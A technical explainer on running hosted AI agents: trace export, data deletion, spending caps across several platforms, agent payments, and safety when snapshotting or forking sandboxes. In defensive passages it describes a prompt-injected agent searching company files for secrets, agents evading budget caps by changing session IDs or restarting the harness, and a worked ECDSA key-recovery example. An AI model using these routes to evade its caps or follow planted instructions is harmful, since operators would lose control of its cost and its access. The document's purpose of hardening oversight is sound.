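To export OpenAI's traces, the customer's program has to request each session's traces a page at a time. Each request returns only the traces that are ready and doesn't set up delivery of later ones. A program that exports once a night could therefore miss a turn that ended a moment earlier and need to request its traces later. Anthropic's customers can fetch events by time and type, or download them from the session viewer, according to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*. Only people with the Developer or Admin role can use the viewer.

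### Deleting user data and keeping evidence

These records contain nearly everything the agent saw, which makes them useful but also means they can contain a lot of personal data. Suppose the repository in the repair job has a test file with a real customer's name and address, and the agent prints the file while looking for the fault, which puts both in the session's record. On Wednesday, that customer asks the company to delete their data.

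If the company deletes the session, it loses the test results and the developer's approval. The colleague who asks on Friday why the function changed will find only the pull request, which shows which lines changed. Keeping or archiving the session preserves its whole history, including the address.

| After deletion of the session | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| Session record | Permanently deleted | Gone from the API; physical cleanup may take longer |
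| Provider's sandbox | Deleted | Cleanup requested |
| Customer's own sandbox | The customer has to clear it | Keeps running until the customer stops it |
| Exported copies | Remain wherever the customer put them | Remain wherever the customer put them |

OpenAI describes deleting a session but doesn't say whether this also deletes the session's traces. A company that promises users complete deletion should ask OpenAI, and could delete a test session to see what remains in the dashboard.

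Deleting a session also leaves behind any notes the agent saved in Claude's memory stores for later sessions. If those notes include the customer's address, another agent could read it months later. The session viewer lists the changes a session made to its memory stores, so the company should check that list before deleting the session. The list may miss data copied by dreaming, an Anthropic feature in limited preview that reads past sessions and updates the memory stores between sessions. To find that data, the company would have to search the stores directly.

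A company that uses its own machines still has this problem, because the results of commands still go into the provider's record. OpenAI says that self-hosting doesn't make the Agents API eligible for zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store a customer's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent. *Cloud environment setup* makes an exception for self-hosted agents, but the overview includes them in the exclusion from zero data retention. A customer who needs the exception should get it confirmed in writing.

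One compromise is to export the record before deleting the session and keep a reduced copy. For the repair job, the company could keep the session ID, the agent's version, the time and name of each tool call, the developer's approval and the pull request number, and drop the messages and command outputs. The colleague could then see who approved the change and whether the agent had run anything between the approval and the pull request, but not the agent's explanation of the fault. If the reduced copy includes the commands themselves, the company would still need to check it, because a command that searched the files for a customer's name would contain that name. How much a company may keep, and for how long, also depends on the law and its contracts.

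The harness can't rewrite Anthropic's log, but a person or program with permission to delete the session can remove the whole log. An employee who had told an agent to copy confidential files could try to hide this by interrupting the session and deleting it, which would also delete the sandbox. OpenAI's customers face the same risk with the session record.

To guard against this, a company can copy events to a separate system while the agent works, using credentials that the agent's developers don't have. A nightly export would be too late if someone deleted the session at noon. The copy contains the same personal data as the original, so when a user asks for deletion, the company has to search the copy too and decide which events to remove without destroying the evidence of what the agent did.

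## Spending limits: where they are counted and what happens when they are reached

A budget is an enforced limit on the money, tokens, model calls or working time a session may use. A session's record shows what an agent cost only after the money is spent, so enforcing a budget requires a program that adds up usage while the agent works and refuses the next step once the total is too high. That program can run on the platform that hosts the agent, in the harness, or at a gateway between the harness and the model.

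| | Claude Managed Agents | Docker Agent | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the count | Anthropic's platform | The harness | The gateway |
| Possible limits | Dollars | Dollars, tokens, working time | Model calls, dollars |
| At the limit | The session pauses | The run ends | The gateway refuses further calls |
| A new count starts | Only with a new session | With a new session or a restarted harness | After an hour by default, or with a new session ID |

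### Claude Managed Agents: a cap on list cost

The customer sets the cap in the `max_list_cost` field when creating the session. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, as of September 2026, the amount is a whole number of US cents, so "25" sets a cap of 25 cents, not $25.

List cost is what the session would cost at Anthropic's public prices. It includes model tokens, web searches at $10 per 1,000, and the session's running time at $0.08 an hour. Fetching a web page is free apart from the tokens the model uses to read it. List cost ignores discounts, so a customer who pays 20% less than list price would reach a $5 cap after being billed about $4. It also excludes anything the agent buys elsewhere and the bill for a sandbox that the customer runs. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a worked example that Anthropic published in July, counted only tokens, so customers who chose a cap then may want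 to check it.

The platform compares total spending with the cap before each model request. If the total is below the cap, the request goes ahead and finishes, whatever it costs. In Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent cap pauses at 53 cents because its last request started below the cap and ended above it.

The session then goes idle with the stop reason `budget_reached` and keeps its history and sandbox. It rejects new messages but still accepts events that settle work already under way, such as a tool's result or a person's approval. If one agent in the session is waiting for an approval when another reaches the cap, the session reports the pending approval as its stop reason. A monitor that checks only for `budget_reached` would miss that session until someone answers the approval request.

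| Change to the cap | Rule |
|---|---|
| Raise it | Allowed at any time; a paused session resumes by itself |
| Lower it | Allowed if the new cap is above what the session has already spent |
| Remove it | Allowed at any time, but the customer can't add another |
| Add one to a session created without it | Not allowed |

A customer who wants to continue the session that paused at 53 cents has to allow for rounding. The platform enforces the cap on the exact cost but reports whole cents, so the session may have spent 53.4 cents, and a new cap of 53 would fail. A cap of 54 would work, though it might allow only one more request.

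Anthropic refuses to create a session with a budget if any agent in it uses a model without a public price, because the platform can't calculate that model's cost.

### Docker Agent: a count in the harness

Docker Agent runs agents that a developer defines in a configuration file, and its harness counts their usage. Docker's *Budget*, as of late November 2026, lists three optional limits. `max_cost` limits spending in dollars, `max_tokens` limits the total number of tokens the model reads and writes during the session, and `max_time` limits working time. The run stops when it reaches any of these limits. If the developer sets none, nothing limits the run's spending.

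`max_time` adds up the duration of the agents' turns and ignores the time between them. In the repair job, the agent works from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. on Monday, then waits 17 hours for an answer. With a three-hour limit, it still has one hour left when the developer replies on Tuesday. If the limit also counted waiting time, it would expire at 5 p.m. on Monday, and the run would stop as soon as the developer replied. Because `max_time` excludes waiting time, it cannot limit how long a machine or a credential is exposed to an attacker, so the customer still needs a maximum lifetime for those.

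Agents that share a budget spend from the same total. The developer can set a budget for the whole run, or name a budget and list the agents that use it. Docker explains that if every agent had its own allowance, a run could multiply its spending by starting more agents. With 50 cents each, a main agent and nine helpers could spend $5. Forked copies of a session raise the same problem.

The harness checks its limits between turns and never interrupts a model call or a tool. If an agent with a ten-minute limit starts an hour-long test in its ninth minute, the test runs to the end.

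When a run reaches a spending limit, the harness ends it without offering to continue. A message identifies the limit and shows the amounts spent and allowed, such as $0.0312 of $0.0300. Docker intends this behavior, because a developer who wants to allow more spending should have to edit the configuration.

The harness keeps its spending counts only in memory, so restarting it resets them to zero, even if it reloads the old conversation. Suppose an agent stops at its $5 cap, and the developer raises the cap to $6 and restarts the harness, expecting to allow one more dollar. The agent can now spend another $6. A harness that crashes and restarts automatically could keep getting new allowances without anyone approving them.

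Docker's harness also differs from Anthropic's platform in how it treats models without a price. It lets them run, counts nothing toward `max_cost` for them, and shows a warning. A developer with a model on a private server should enter a price for that model or rely on the token and time limits.

As in AgentCore, a spending count kept in the harness is also vulnerable if the agent's commands run on the same machine, because they might edit the configuration file or restart the harness.

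### LiteLLM: a count at a gateway

LiteLLM is a gateway that receives an agent's model calls and forwards them to the company that runs the model. A gateway suits an organisation whose teams use different harnesses, because it can apply the same limits to all of them. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, as of early December 2026, describes two limits for each session, `max_iterations` on the number of model calls and `max_budget_per_session` on their cost in dollars.

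After each successful call, the gateway adds the cost to the session's total. Before the next call, it checks the total and returns error 429 ("Too Many Requests") if the session is over its limit. The gateway can't pause the agent or stop its machine, so the harness has to handle the error. A harness that just keeps retrying could go on for hours, although the refused calls never reach the model.

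The gateway receives only a stream of calls, so each call has to include its session ID, either in a header named `x-litellm-trace-id` or in the request's metadata. The administrator can make the ID compulsory with the `require_trace_id_on_calls_by_agent` setting.

| Session ID on the call | Effect |
|---|---|
| Same as on earlier calls | The gateway adds the call to the existing count |
| Missing, and the setting is on | The gateway rejects the call with error 400 |
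| Missing, and the setting is off | The gateway has no session to charge, so neither limit applies |
| Different from earlier calls | The gateway starts a new count from zero |

A changed ID is the hardest case to notice because every call looks valid. If a bug makes the harness generate a new ID for each call, an agent limited to 25 calls and $5 can run indefinitely, and the gateway's records will show thousands of cheap sessions. An attacker could do the same on purpose. In an example from LiteLLM, the agent forwards the header that groups its calls, so code that controls the agent and has its gateway key can invent IDs. A proxy outside the sandbox could set the ID instead.

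Even with a constant ID, the count expires after an hour by default. In the repair job, Tuesday's work would begin with the full allowance. LiteLLM doesn't specify whether the hour starts with the session's first call or its latest one. If it starts with the first, an agent working for eight hours under a $5 cap could spend about $40. Administrators can lengthen the period, which should exceed the longest job, including time spent waiting for people.

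A budget on the agent's gateway key covers these gaps because it counts all spending under that key, regardless of session ID. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* gives the example of a key limited to $10 a day and $100 a month. A runaway session could then waste the day's $10 without using up the $100 for the month.

The gateway normally checks each key's budget against a fast counter that can undercount spending after a restart, so an agent could overspend until the counter catches up with the database. Administrators can require a check against the database instead. The gateway then rejects calls whenever it can't verify the spending, so a fault in the accounting can stop every agent in the company. For agents working unattended on untrusted material, stopping is probably better than overspending.

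### Calculating the overshoot

When a single agent's spending is checked between requests, it can exceed the cap by the cost of one request, as in the 53-cent example. The excess grows when several agents work at once. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* explains that each agent in a shared session has its own thread and conversation, but all the threads share one budget.

Suppose a session has a $5.00 cap and has spent $4.99. Eight threads are ready to send their next requests, and each request can cost up to $0.30.

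1. The platform checks each request against the recorded total. Because $4.99 is below $5.00, all eight can start before any of them has finished.
2. Together they can cost 8 × $0.30 = $2.40.
3. The total can reach $4.99 + $2.40 = $7.39. Every thread then pauses before its next request.

The session has gone $2.39 over its cap, or almost 48%. In general, the total stays below the cap plus the number of threads multiplied by the cost of the most expensive request. A customer who can't spend more than $5.00 would have to set the cap at $2.60, and the session might then pause with nearly half the money unspent. Limiting the number of agents that work at the same time leaves less of the budget unused.

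A gateway can avoid most of the overshoot by charging for a request in advance. For budgets such as those on keys and teams, LiteLLM reserves the estimated maximum cost of each request and replaces it with the real cost afterwards. In the example, the first thread's reservation would bring the total to $5.29, so the gateway would reject the request and spending would stay at $4.99.

Reservations can also stop an agent too early. If a request could cost $2.00 but usually costs 10 cents, the gateway would refuse requests once the agent had spent just over $3.00. Developers can reduce the estimate by limiting the length of each answer. LiteLLM's instructions for session caps describe only a check against past spending, so a customer with many parallel agents should also put a budget on the key.

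Developers who build on GitHub's Copilot agent can set a session limit with the `maxAiCredits` option. GitHub's *Configure a session limit* calls this a "soft cap" because the program checks usage after each model call returns.

### Turns and dollars in the Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK lets developers run Anthropic's harness inside their own programs. It has separate limits on the number of turns and on spending, and both are off by default.

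| | `max_turns` | `max_budget_usd` |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Round trips in which the model uses tools | Estimated cost, including the cost of subagents |
| Result at the limit | `error_max_turns` | `error_max_budget_usd` |
| A new count starts | With a message that was still queued when the limit stopped the agent | With each new call to the SDK, or after a `/clear` command |

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates the turn limit with a job similar to the repair job. The model runs the tests in its first turn, reads two files in the second, and edits the code and runs the tests again in the third. With `max_turns` set to 2, the agent would have diagnosed the fault but not edited the code.

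The number of turns is a poor guide to cost because the conversation grows as the agent works, and the model processes it again for each request. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper but not free. Thirty turns cost 60 cents at 2 cents each, but $12 at 40 cents each. A $5 budget would cover 250 turns at the lower price and run out during the 13th at the higher one.

A dollar limit is slow to stop a cheap loop. An agent that keeps rerunning a failing test at 2 cents a turn could do so 250 times before reaching a $5 budget, perhaps creating files or sending requests to other people's servers each time. A developer could reasonably use `max_turns` to stop an agent that is stuck and `max_budget_usd` to stop one whose work is too expensive.

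The dollar limit applies to one call to the SDK, and a session can include many calls. According to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, as of November 2026, a call that resumes an earlier session reports the whole session's cost but counts only its own spending toward the limit. If Monday's work cost $4.80 and the developer resumes the session on Tuesday with a $5 limit, the total can reach $9.80 before the agent stops. To keep the whole job to about $5, the developer would set Tuesday's limit at $0.20. In Claude Managed Agents, the cap covers the whole session, so the platform would do this subtraction.

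The SDK's cost figures are also estimates. It calculates them from a price list included in the software unless the developer supplies another, so an old version may use outdated prices. Anthropic advises developers not to bill their own customers from these figures.

### Tokens, machines, paid tools and purchases

An agent can run up several largely independent kinds of cost. One short model request, costing perhaps a cent, can start a test that occupies a large machine all night or buy a dataset for $100. A limit on tokens would cover only the model request, not the machine time or the purchase.

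| Cost | Example from a repair job | Limit that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | Reading the repository again and again | A token or dollar cap on model requests |
| Machine time | A test that never finishes | A timeout on the command, and a maximum lifetime for the sandbox |
| Paid tools | Hundreds of web searches | A cap on calls to that tool, or a dollar cap that includes them |
| Purchases outside | A licence for a software package | A spending limit on the wallet or payment service |

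`max_list_cost` caps the combined cost of the first three, but counts it only at Anthropic's own prices. At $0.08 an hour, running time alone would take more than 60 hours to reach $5, so a cap chosen with tokens in mind does almost nothing to limit a stuck command. The platform also checks the total only at the next model request, which may never come if a command never finishes.

Counting tokens and purchases toward a single limit would make it weaker. If a repair job normally needs $3 of tokens and a $20 licence, a single limit would have to be at least $23. An agent stuck in a loop could then spend all $23 on tokens, and an agent following a malicious instruction could spend it all on an unwanted purchase. With separate limits, token spending stops near $3 and purchases stop at $20.

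AgentCore handles an agent's purchases separately, in payment sessions. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server responds with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The payment service, which AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced as a preview, then pays from a wallet the developer has connected. Each payment session expires after a set time, after which AWS refuses payments even if money is left. One AWS code sample lets the agent spend up to $100 within 60 minutes. The expiry limits how long an attacker can use a forgotten payment session, but the spending limit is optional, so developers have to remember to include it.

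The payment service can enforce its limit even when the harness is broken or under an attacker's control, but it can't check whether a purchase makes sense.

### Pausing and terminating

In Avilla's example, an agent researches a market with a deliberately low cap of 10 cents. It pauses at 12 cents after 11 tool calls, before writing any of its report. Avilla then raises the cap to $5.00, and the agent resumes and finishes at a total of $1.83. Ending the session instead of pausing it would have wasted all the research, and starting again would be a serious loss for a job that had already cost $50.

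Pausing a session also leaves the cause of the spending in place. Suppose the agent in the repair job reads a web page with hidden instructions, installs a tampered package, and reaches its cap while searching the company's files for secrets. The paused session still has the package in its sandbox and the instructions in its conversation. It can also still use the credentials in its vault, which Anthropic lets all the agents in a session share. If the operator sees only that the job reached its cap and raises it, the agent continues its search.

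Reaching the spending limit blocks the next model request but does not stop programs that are already running. On a machine that the customer supplies, a malicious process can therefore keep copying files while the agent waits.

Before raising a cap, someone should check what the session spent the last of its budget on. Repeated test runs on one file suggest a hard bug, but reading folders unrelated to the task is a reason to leave the cap alone, refuse any approval the session is waiting for, shut down the machine and revoke the credentials. An interrupt won't work here because Anthropic ignores interrupts while a session is paused at its budget.

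Terminating a run may leave the machine untouched, so it isn't always safer than pausing. Docker's stop ends the agent's loop, but Docker doesn't list clearing the machine among its effects. AgentCore destroys the machine when it reaches its maximum lifetime, along with any attacker's processes and the agent's unsaved work. For a short job on a stranger's code, destroying everything is usually better because the job costs little to run again. Pausing is more useful for a long job on the company's own code.

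When a GitHub Copilot session has used up its credits, the program prompts a person to decide what to do, and the agent can't continue until they answer. This works well while a developer is watching, but a session that reaches its limit overnight will wait until someone is back to respond.

Anthropic can notify the customer's server when a session reaches its cap, and Avilla suggests letting a supervising program decide whether to raise the cap. If that program adds $5 every time, the session no longer has a limit. The program needs a limit on the number of increases, such as two per job, after which a person has to review the session.

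### A cap on each scheduled run

Anthropic's customers can schedule an agent to run regularly, for example to check a repository for security flaws every night. Each run is a new session. According to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, as of November 2026, the customer can set a budget for the schedule, and the platform copies that budget to each session. With a budget of "2000", each run can spend about $20, however much earlier runs have spent.

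| Schedule | Runs in 30 days | Possible spending, before any overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Once a night | 30 | $600 |
| Once an hour | 720 | $14,400 |
| Every 15 minutes | 2,880 | $57,600 |

A typing error in a schedule can cause a large bill. In cron, the notation used for schedules, `0 2 * * *` means once a day at 2 a.m. If the developer types `* 2 * * *` instead, the agent starts every minute from 2:00 to 2:59. Those 60 runs could cost $1,200 in one night without any of them exceeding its $20 cap. A limit on how fast the customer can create sessions might block some of the runs, but it isn't a reliable way to control costs.

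Pausing the schedule prevents later scheduled runs, but sessions that have already started keep running and costing money, and people can still start runs by hand. Lowering the schedule's budget affects only future runs. In the example, a developer who noticed the error at 2:30 would have to pause the schedule and then interrupt about 30 sessions or lower their caps one by one.

To limit total spending, the customer needs a budget that spans multiple runs. Avilla recommends combining session budgets with spending limits for the whole organisation or workspace. A customer could also write a program that adds up the list cost of each run and pauses the schedule at a chosen amount, which has to leave room for the sessions still running. If the customer can spend $600 a month and up to five runs overlap, the program should add the unspent part of the running sessions' caps to the recorded total,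 and pause the schedule once that sum leaves less than $20 of the $600 for another run.

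## What copies of a running machine share

A forked machine, unlike the fresh machines used for the scheduled runs in the last example, starts with everything the original had in memory, including its keys, its open connections and the numbers from which its programs generate random values. Most programs rely on nobody else having these and never check. Firecracker, the open-source software that runs Amazon's microVMs and E2B's sandboxes, is a useful example because its developers have documented the problem and which parts of it they leave to others.

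### Two machines from one snapshot

To take a memory snapshot, Firecracker pauses the machine's virtual processors and writes two files. One contains all of the machine's memory, and the other contains the state of its virtual devices and the processors' registers, which include the position of the next instruction. According to Firecracker, a restore also needs the machine's disk files, so the operator has to keep a copy of the disk from the same moment.

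To start a copy, Firecracker loads the snapshot files into a new virtual machine, and the processors continue from the next instruction. When the copy changes a page of memory, it gets a private version of that page, so the snapshot stays the same. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, describes how AWS Lambda's SnapStart feature uses such copies to skip the slow work of loading and preparing a program.

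Suppose the harness in the repair job takes a snapshot at 4 p.m. on Monday, while the test server is running. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the developer starts two copies from the snapshot to try two repairs.

| In the snapshot | Effect in both copies | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| A program's random-number state | The program produces the same "random" numbers | Two users get the same password or login token |
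| Identifiers | Both machines present the same ID | A monitoring tool merges their records |
| Keys and tokens | Both machines can use them | A theft from either copy exposes both |
| An open database connection | Both test servers try to continue it | Queries fail or the database drops the connection |
| The clock | It still shows Monday, 4 p.m. | An expired token looks valid, and one issued on Tuesday looks as if it isn't valid yet |

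The connection fails because the database has a record of only one client. Each side of a connection numbers the data it sends, and both copies continue from the same number. A query from the second copy can therefore look like a repeat of data the database has already received.

Besides the time of day, Linux keeps a monotonic clock, which programs use to measure timeouts. On some hosts, restoring a snapshot used to make this clock jump forward by the time since the snapshot was taken. In the example, it would have jumped 17 hours, and any shorter timeout would have expired immediately. Firecracker fixed this in version 1.16.0 and added an option, `clock_realtime`, for operators who want the clock to advance.

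Customers can also get copies without forking anything. AWS's *Working with snapshots* explains that Lambda MicroVMs start every machine from a snapshot of the customer's prepared application, so all machines from one image version begin in the same state. If a web server generates a secret for signing login cookies when it starts, and it starts while AWS is building the image, every user's machine has the same secret. A user whose agent can read the secret on one machine could forge a login to another user's machine.

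### How a repeated number exposes a signing key

A digital signature proves that the holder of a private key approved a message. Two widely used schemes, DSA and its elliptic-curve version ECDSA, need a new secret number for every signature.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | A large public prime number; "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts |
| x | The private key |
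| k | The secret one-time number |
| r | A public number computed from k, included in the signature |
| h | A number computed from the message, which anyone with the message can calculate |
| s | The other half of the signature |

The signer calculates s = (h + x·r)/k mod n. An observer who sees one signature knows h, r and s, but has one equation with two unknowns, x and k.

Now suppose two copies of a machine have the same private key and the same random-number state. They use the same k to sign different messages:

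s1 = (h1 + x·r)/k mod n

s2 = (h2 + x·r)/k mod n

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key, leaving s1 − s2 = (h1 − h2)/k. Therefore:

k = (h1 − h2)/(s1 − s2) mod n

With k known, either signature gives the private key:

x = (s1·k − h1)/r mod n

In a small example, n = 11 and r = 8. The first signature has h1 = 5 and s1 = 2, and the second has h2 = 9 and s2 = 7. Then k = (5 − 9)/(2 − 7) = 4/5 mod 11. Dividing by 5 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 5 × 9 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. So k = 4 × 9 mod 11 = 3. The private key is x = (2 × 3 − 5)/8 = 1/8 mod 11, which is 7, because 8 × 7 = 56 also leaves a remainder of 1. Real keys are hundreds of bits long, but a computer can still do the calculation almost instantly.

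The attacker needs only the two messages and their signatures, not access to either machine. The repeated r shows which signatures to use. If the copies sign the same message, the signatures are identical and don't expose the key. But a developer who forks a machine to try two repairs will get two different programs, and if each copy signs and publishes its own build, anyone who downloads both could calculate the key and sign malicious software with it. Some libraries avoid this by calculating k from the private key and the message, so that different messages give different values even on identical machines.

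Ristenpart and Yilek demonstrated such attacks in 2010, in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*. They ran virtual machines from the same snapshot more than once, which let them compromise encrypted web connections and recover a server's DSA signing key. They also proposed mixing the message and other inputs into the random numbers used for cryptography, which limits the damage when the randomness repeats.

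Cloud providers later began to clone machines deliberately to start them faster. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker et al., 2021) distinguishes two problems with this. Saved memory may contain secrets, and clones need to become different from each other before they generate new secrets. The paper presents an interface for each problem. A program can use `MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND` to mark memory for erasure when the machine suspends, which keeps secrets out of the snapshot. VmGenId gives each restored machine a new ID, and Firecracker has since adopted this approach.

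### A new generation ID for each copy

The generation ID is a random 16-byte number that Firecracker places in the machine's memory. According to UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, cloning a machine changes the ID, but moving a running machine to another host does not, because only one machine exists afterwards.

1. While the copy's processors are still paused, Firecracker writes a new ID and sends the copy's kernel a notification.
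2. The processors resume, and programs can run again.
3. The kernel handles the notification and uses the new ID to reseed its random-number generator, which means giving the generator a new starting point.
4. From then on, programs that ask the kernel for random numbers get different ones in each copy.

Linux has supported this since version 5.18, and on some ARM systems since 6.10. Programs can run between the second and third steps, before the kernel has reseeded. AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024), a set of conference slides, calls the mechanism "slightly racy" for this reason.

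Sources differ on how dangerous that interval is. LWN, a news site about Linux, reported that a restored machine repeats the earlier sequence of random data until something new enters the generator. According to Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, two copies would normally get different numbers, because Linux mixes timing data and, where available, output from the processor's hardware generator into each result. But the document leaves open whether the added noise is strong enough for security, and recommends assuming that it isn't.

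An operator can make the kernel in each copy produce different random numbers by running a small program there before the agent's code resumes. The program adds fresh random bytes to the kernel's pool with the `RNDADDENTROPY` command, then forces a reseed with `RNDRESEEDCRNG`. The document's written steps are safer to follow than its sample program, which omits `RNDRESEEDCRNG` and uses an older command that the document describes as having no effect.

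The document also suggests waiting for a signal, added in Linux 6.8, that tells programs when the kernel has reseeded. In *Revert "vmgenid: emit uevent when VMGENID updates"*, Donenfeld (2024) proposed removing that signal, writing that he had rejected the change and that it seemed to have gone in by mistake. An operator who plans to use the signal should check that their kernel sends it.

Even the basic mechanism may have failed to reseed some copies made with versions before 1.16.0. According to that version's notes, the generation-ID device had a hardware name that didn't match the one in Linux, so kernels before 6.10 didn't connect their driver to it correctly. *Entropy for Clones* lists 6.1 as the newest guest kernel that Firecracker supports. The notes list no effect on random numbers, but the device does nothing in a kernel without a driver for it.

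### What Firecracker leaves to the operator

Reseeding the kernel helps only when programs get new random numbers from it. Many programs get a seed from the kernel once, at start-up, and then generate later numbers from state they keep in memory. Python's `secrets` module uses the kernel every time, while the ordinary functions in its `random` module continue a sequence held in the program. If the test server had loaded `random` before the snapshot, both copies would continue the same sequence, even if the kernel had been reseeded.

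Firecracker's developers write that this problem has "no generic solution under the current programming model" and advise against using such generators before a snapshot. While snapshots were a preview feature, the developers also recommended against production use unless the operator could guarantee uniqueness. Firecracker dropped the preview label in version 1.13.0. In *docs: add documentation and CHANGELOG entry for VMClock*, an early 2026 addition to Firecracker's documentation, Chalios confirms that applications' identifiers, cached random numbers and cryptographic tokens still appear in every copy and that users have to deal with them.

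Chalios's addition also describes a tool for doing so, a virtual device called VMClock with a counter that changes whenever a machine starts from a snapshot. The new value is available as soon as the processors resume, so the counter avoids the gap that affects the generation ID. A cryptographic library could check the counter before producing each random number and reseed if it had changed. Firecracker added the device in March 2026, but the library and the kernel must also support it. Itazuri (2026) posted a seventh version of the necessary Linux patches, *ptp: vmclock*, in January, and Chalios told users of standard kernels to apply them by hand until Linux included them. According to Firecracker, VMClock didn't at first help the copy correct its time, despite its name.

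OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, also keeps random state of its own. AWS provides a patched version for Lambda MicroVMs and tells customers to use it. AWS also lets customers define a `/run` hook, code that runs when a new machine starts from the image. Other operators can write their own equivalent. For the two copies in the repair job, a sensible order would be:

1. Reseed the kernel, then restart any program that has its own random-number state.
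2. Correct the clock.
3. Replace identifiers that must be unique.
4. Close inherited connections and open new ones.
5. Obtain new credentials for this copy and delete the inherited ones.

A copy should reseed its random number generator before generating a new key, because otherwise it could generate the same key as another copy. It should also correct its clock before making encrypted connections, because these depend on certificates that are valid only between set dates.

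Linux distributions may save a random seed in a file, usually `/var/lib/systemd/random-seed`. Firecracker recommends deleting this file before taking the snapshot. The kernel also creates a `boot_id` when it starts, and programs can't change it afterwards. Every copy has the same `boot_id`, so an operator who needs different values has to mount another file over it.

A hook can delete a key from a copy but not from the snapshot, so the next copy will have the key again. E2B keeps a paused machine's memory indefinitely by default, so an old key can return much later. Giving each copy its own credential lets the operator cut off one copy without stopping the others, provided the original machine's credential no longer works.

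It's safer never to load the key into the machine. Unikraft's *Release 11* (2026) pairs its snapshot and branching features with a "network shield" that adds secrets to traffic outside the microVM, as Cloudflare's handlers do. Such a proxy needs a way to tell copies apart. If it identifies a machine by a token in its memory, both copies will have the same token and get the same access.

### DeltaBox: many branches in one machine

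Some agents need far more copies than the two in the repair job. In a tree search, an agent tries an action, scores the result, and often returns to an earlier state to try something else. Training a model by reinforcement learning can require dozens of copies of one starting state at every step. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that each step of a tree search changed on average 12.2% of a process's memory and about 0.005% of the files, so saving the entire machine each time mostly copies unchanged data.

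DeltaBox saves the changes while the agent is waiting for the model's next answer.

1. The agent's process forks, a standard Linux operation that duplicates a process almost instantly because both versions share memory until one changes it. The duplicate freezes and becomes a template.
2. DeltaBox makes the current layer of changed files read-only and adds an empty writable layer on top.
3. In the background, an existing tool called CRIU writes the process to disk as a fallback.

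To return to an earlier state, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches to the earlier file layers and forks the frozen template. If it has discarded the template to save memory, it uses the CRIU copy instead.

The team tested this on software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. They recorded 30-iteration tree searches by an agent using the Qwen3-Coder-30B model, then replayed the saves and restores from those searches on six systems. The average search had 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores.

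| System | Mean save | Mean restore | Unit it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Process and task files |
| E2B, run on the team's server | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms | Whole virtual machine |
| CubeSandbox, another microVM sandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | Whole virtual machine |
| Firecracker's incremental snapshots | 647.9 ms | 2,568 ms | Whole virtual machine |
| CRIU plus file copies | 567.6 ms | 609.5 ms | Process and task files |
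| Copying files and rerunning commands | 313.2 ms | 14,221 ms | Files only |

DeltaBox's fallback from disk took 9.29 milliseconds. In a replay of 12 complete searches, DeltaBox added 1 to 2% to the time spent on the model and the agent's actions, while E2B added 64 to 86%. The comparison is reasonably fair to E2B because it used incremental snapshots, which are much faster than E2B's published pause times.

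For training, the team started up to 64 copies of a process, which took 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy. They then estimated how busy this would keep the graphics processors by dividing the time spent generating answers and training by the total time, including sandbox creation. The estimates were 95 to 97% for DeltaBox and 66 to 67% for E2B. The team calculated these percentages from separately measured times, not from a full training run.

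A connection to the model is hard to fork because the program's networking threads don't survive the fork. DeltaBox therefore keeps all model connections in a separate proxy process, which exchanges short messages with the agent. A request in progress during a save continues in the proxy, and the agent receives the answer afterwards. As with any restore, a rollback doesn't undo changes on remote servers.

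The branches also share more than the copies in Firecracker do. They have separate processes and versions of the task's files, but use the same kernel, proxy, and files outside the task's repository. If one branch changed a system setting in `/etc`, the change would appear in the others, and a rollback wouldn't remove it.

### TimeTravelContainer: copying a whole container

DeltaBox can fork its template only when the agent has a single thread. Many tools run several processes with many threads, and *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies all of them together. The system extends gVisor, which handles a container's system calls in its own code and keeps its own records of processes, open files and internal connections. The system can therefore duplicate those records without changing the host's kernel or needing administrator rights. The copies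 share each page of memory until one of them changes it.

An NVIDIA team tested copying prepared sessions of chip-design programs, which can take minutes to load a design. They replayed fixed sequences of tool commands with no language model running. Copying a prepared session of Innovus, a layout program, took 1.03 seconds for one processor design, compared with 86.5 seconds to save the session and load it into a new process. For a larger design, the times were 3.01 and 185.7 seconds.

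Six copies of the smaller design used 7.5 gigabytes of memory when they started, compared with 25.1 for separately loaded sessions. After each had made its own edits, the copies used 12.2 gigabytes and the separate sessions used 27.9. The saving shrinks as copies change more of their memory, and on the larger design it fell from 72% to 34%.

A second test used KLayout, which checks chip layouts for errors. For the largest design, checking one candidate took 49.3 seconds in a forked copy and 8,527 seconds when the program started from scratch, a speedup of 173 times. That figure excludes the time needed to prepare the session that the system forks. Ten checks took 9,032 seconds including preparation, so the preparation took about 8,540 seconds, roughly as long as one conventional check. Forking would therefore save almost no time on a single candidate, but it would cut the time for ten from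 almost 24 hours to 2.5.

Each copy gets its own network stack, and connections between programs inside the container are copied with it. Guo and colleagues don't explain what happens to a connection with an outside server. An agent with an open database session should probably close it before the fork and let each copy open a new one.

The system can also write an idle copy's changed memory to disk, or start a copy on another computer and fetch its memory over the network or from shared storage. Both help when memory is scarce, but any key in that memory also goes to the disk or the other computer.

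### Deciding when to save

Saving after every action wastes memory if most actions only read files. In one typical search, 77% of DeltaBox's save points followed such actions. Under an optional rule, DeltaBox records an action without saving the process if every command in it is on a list of read-only commands, such as `cat` and `grep`, and none sends its output to a file. To return to that point, DeltaBox restores the last full save and runs the read-only commands again.

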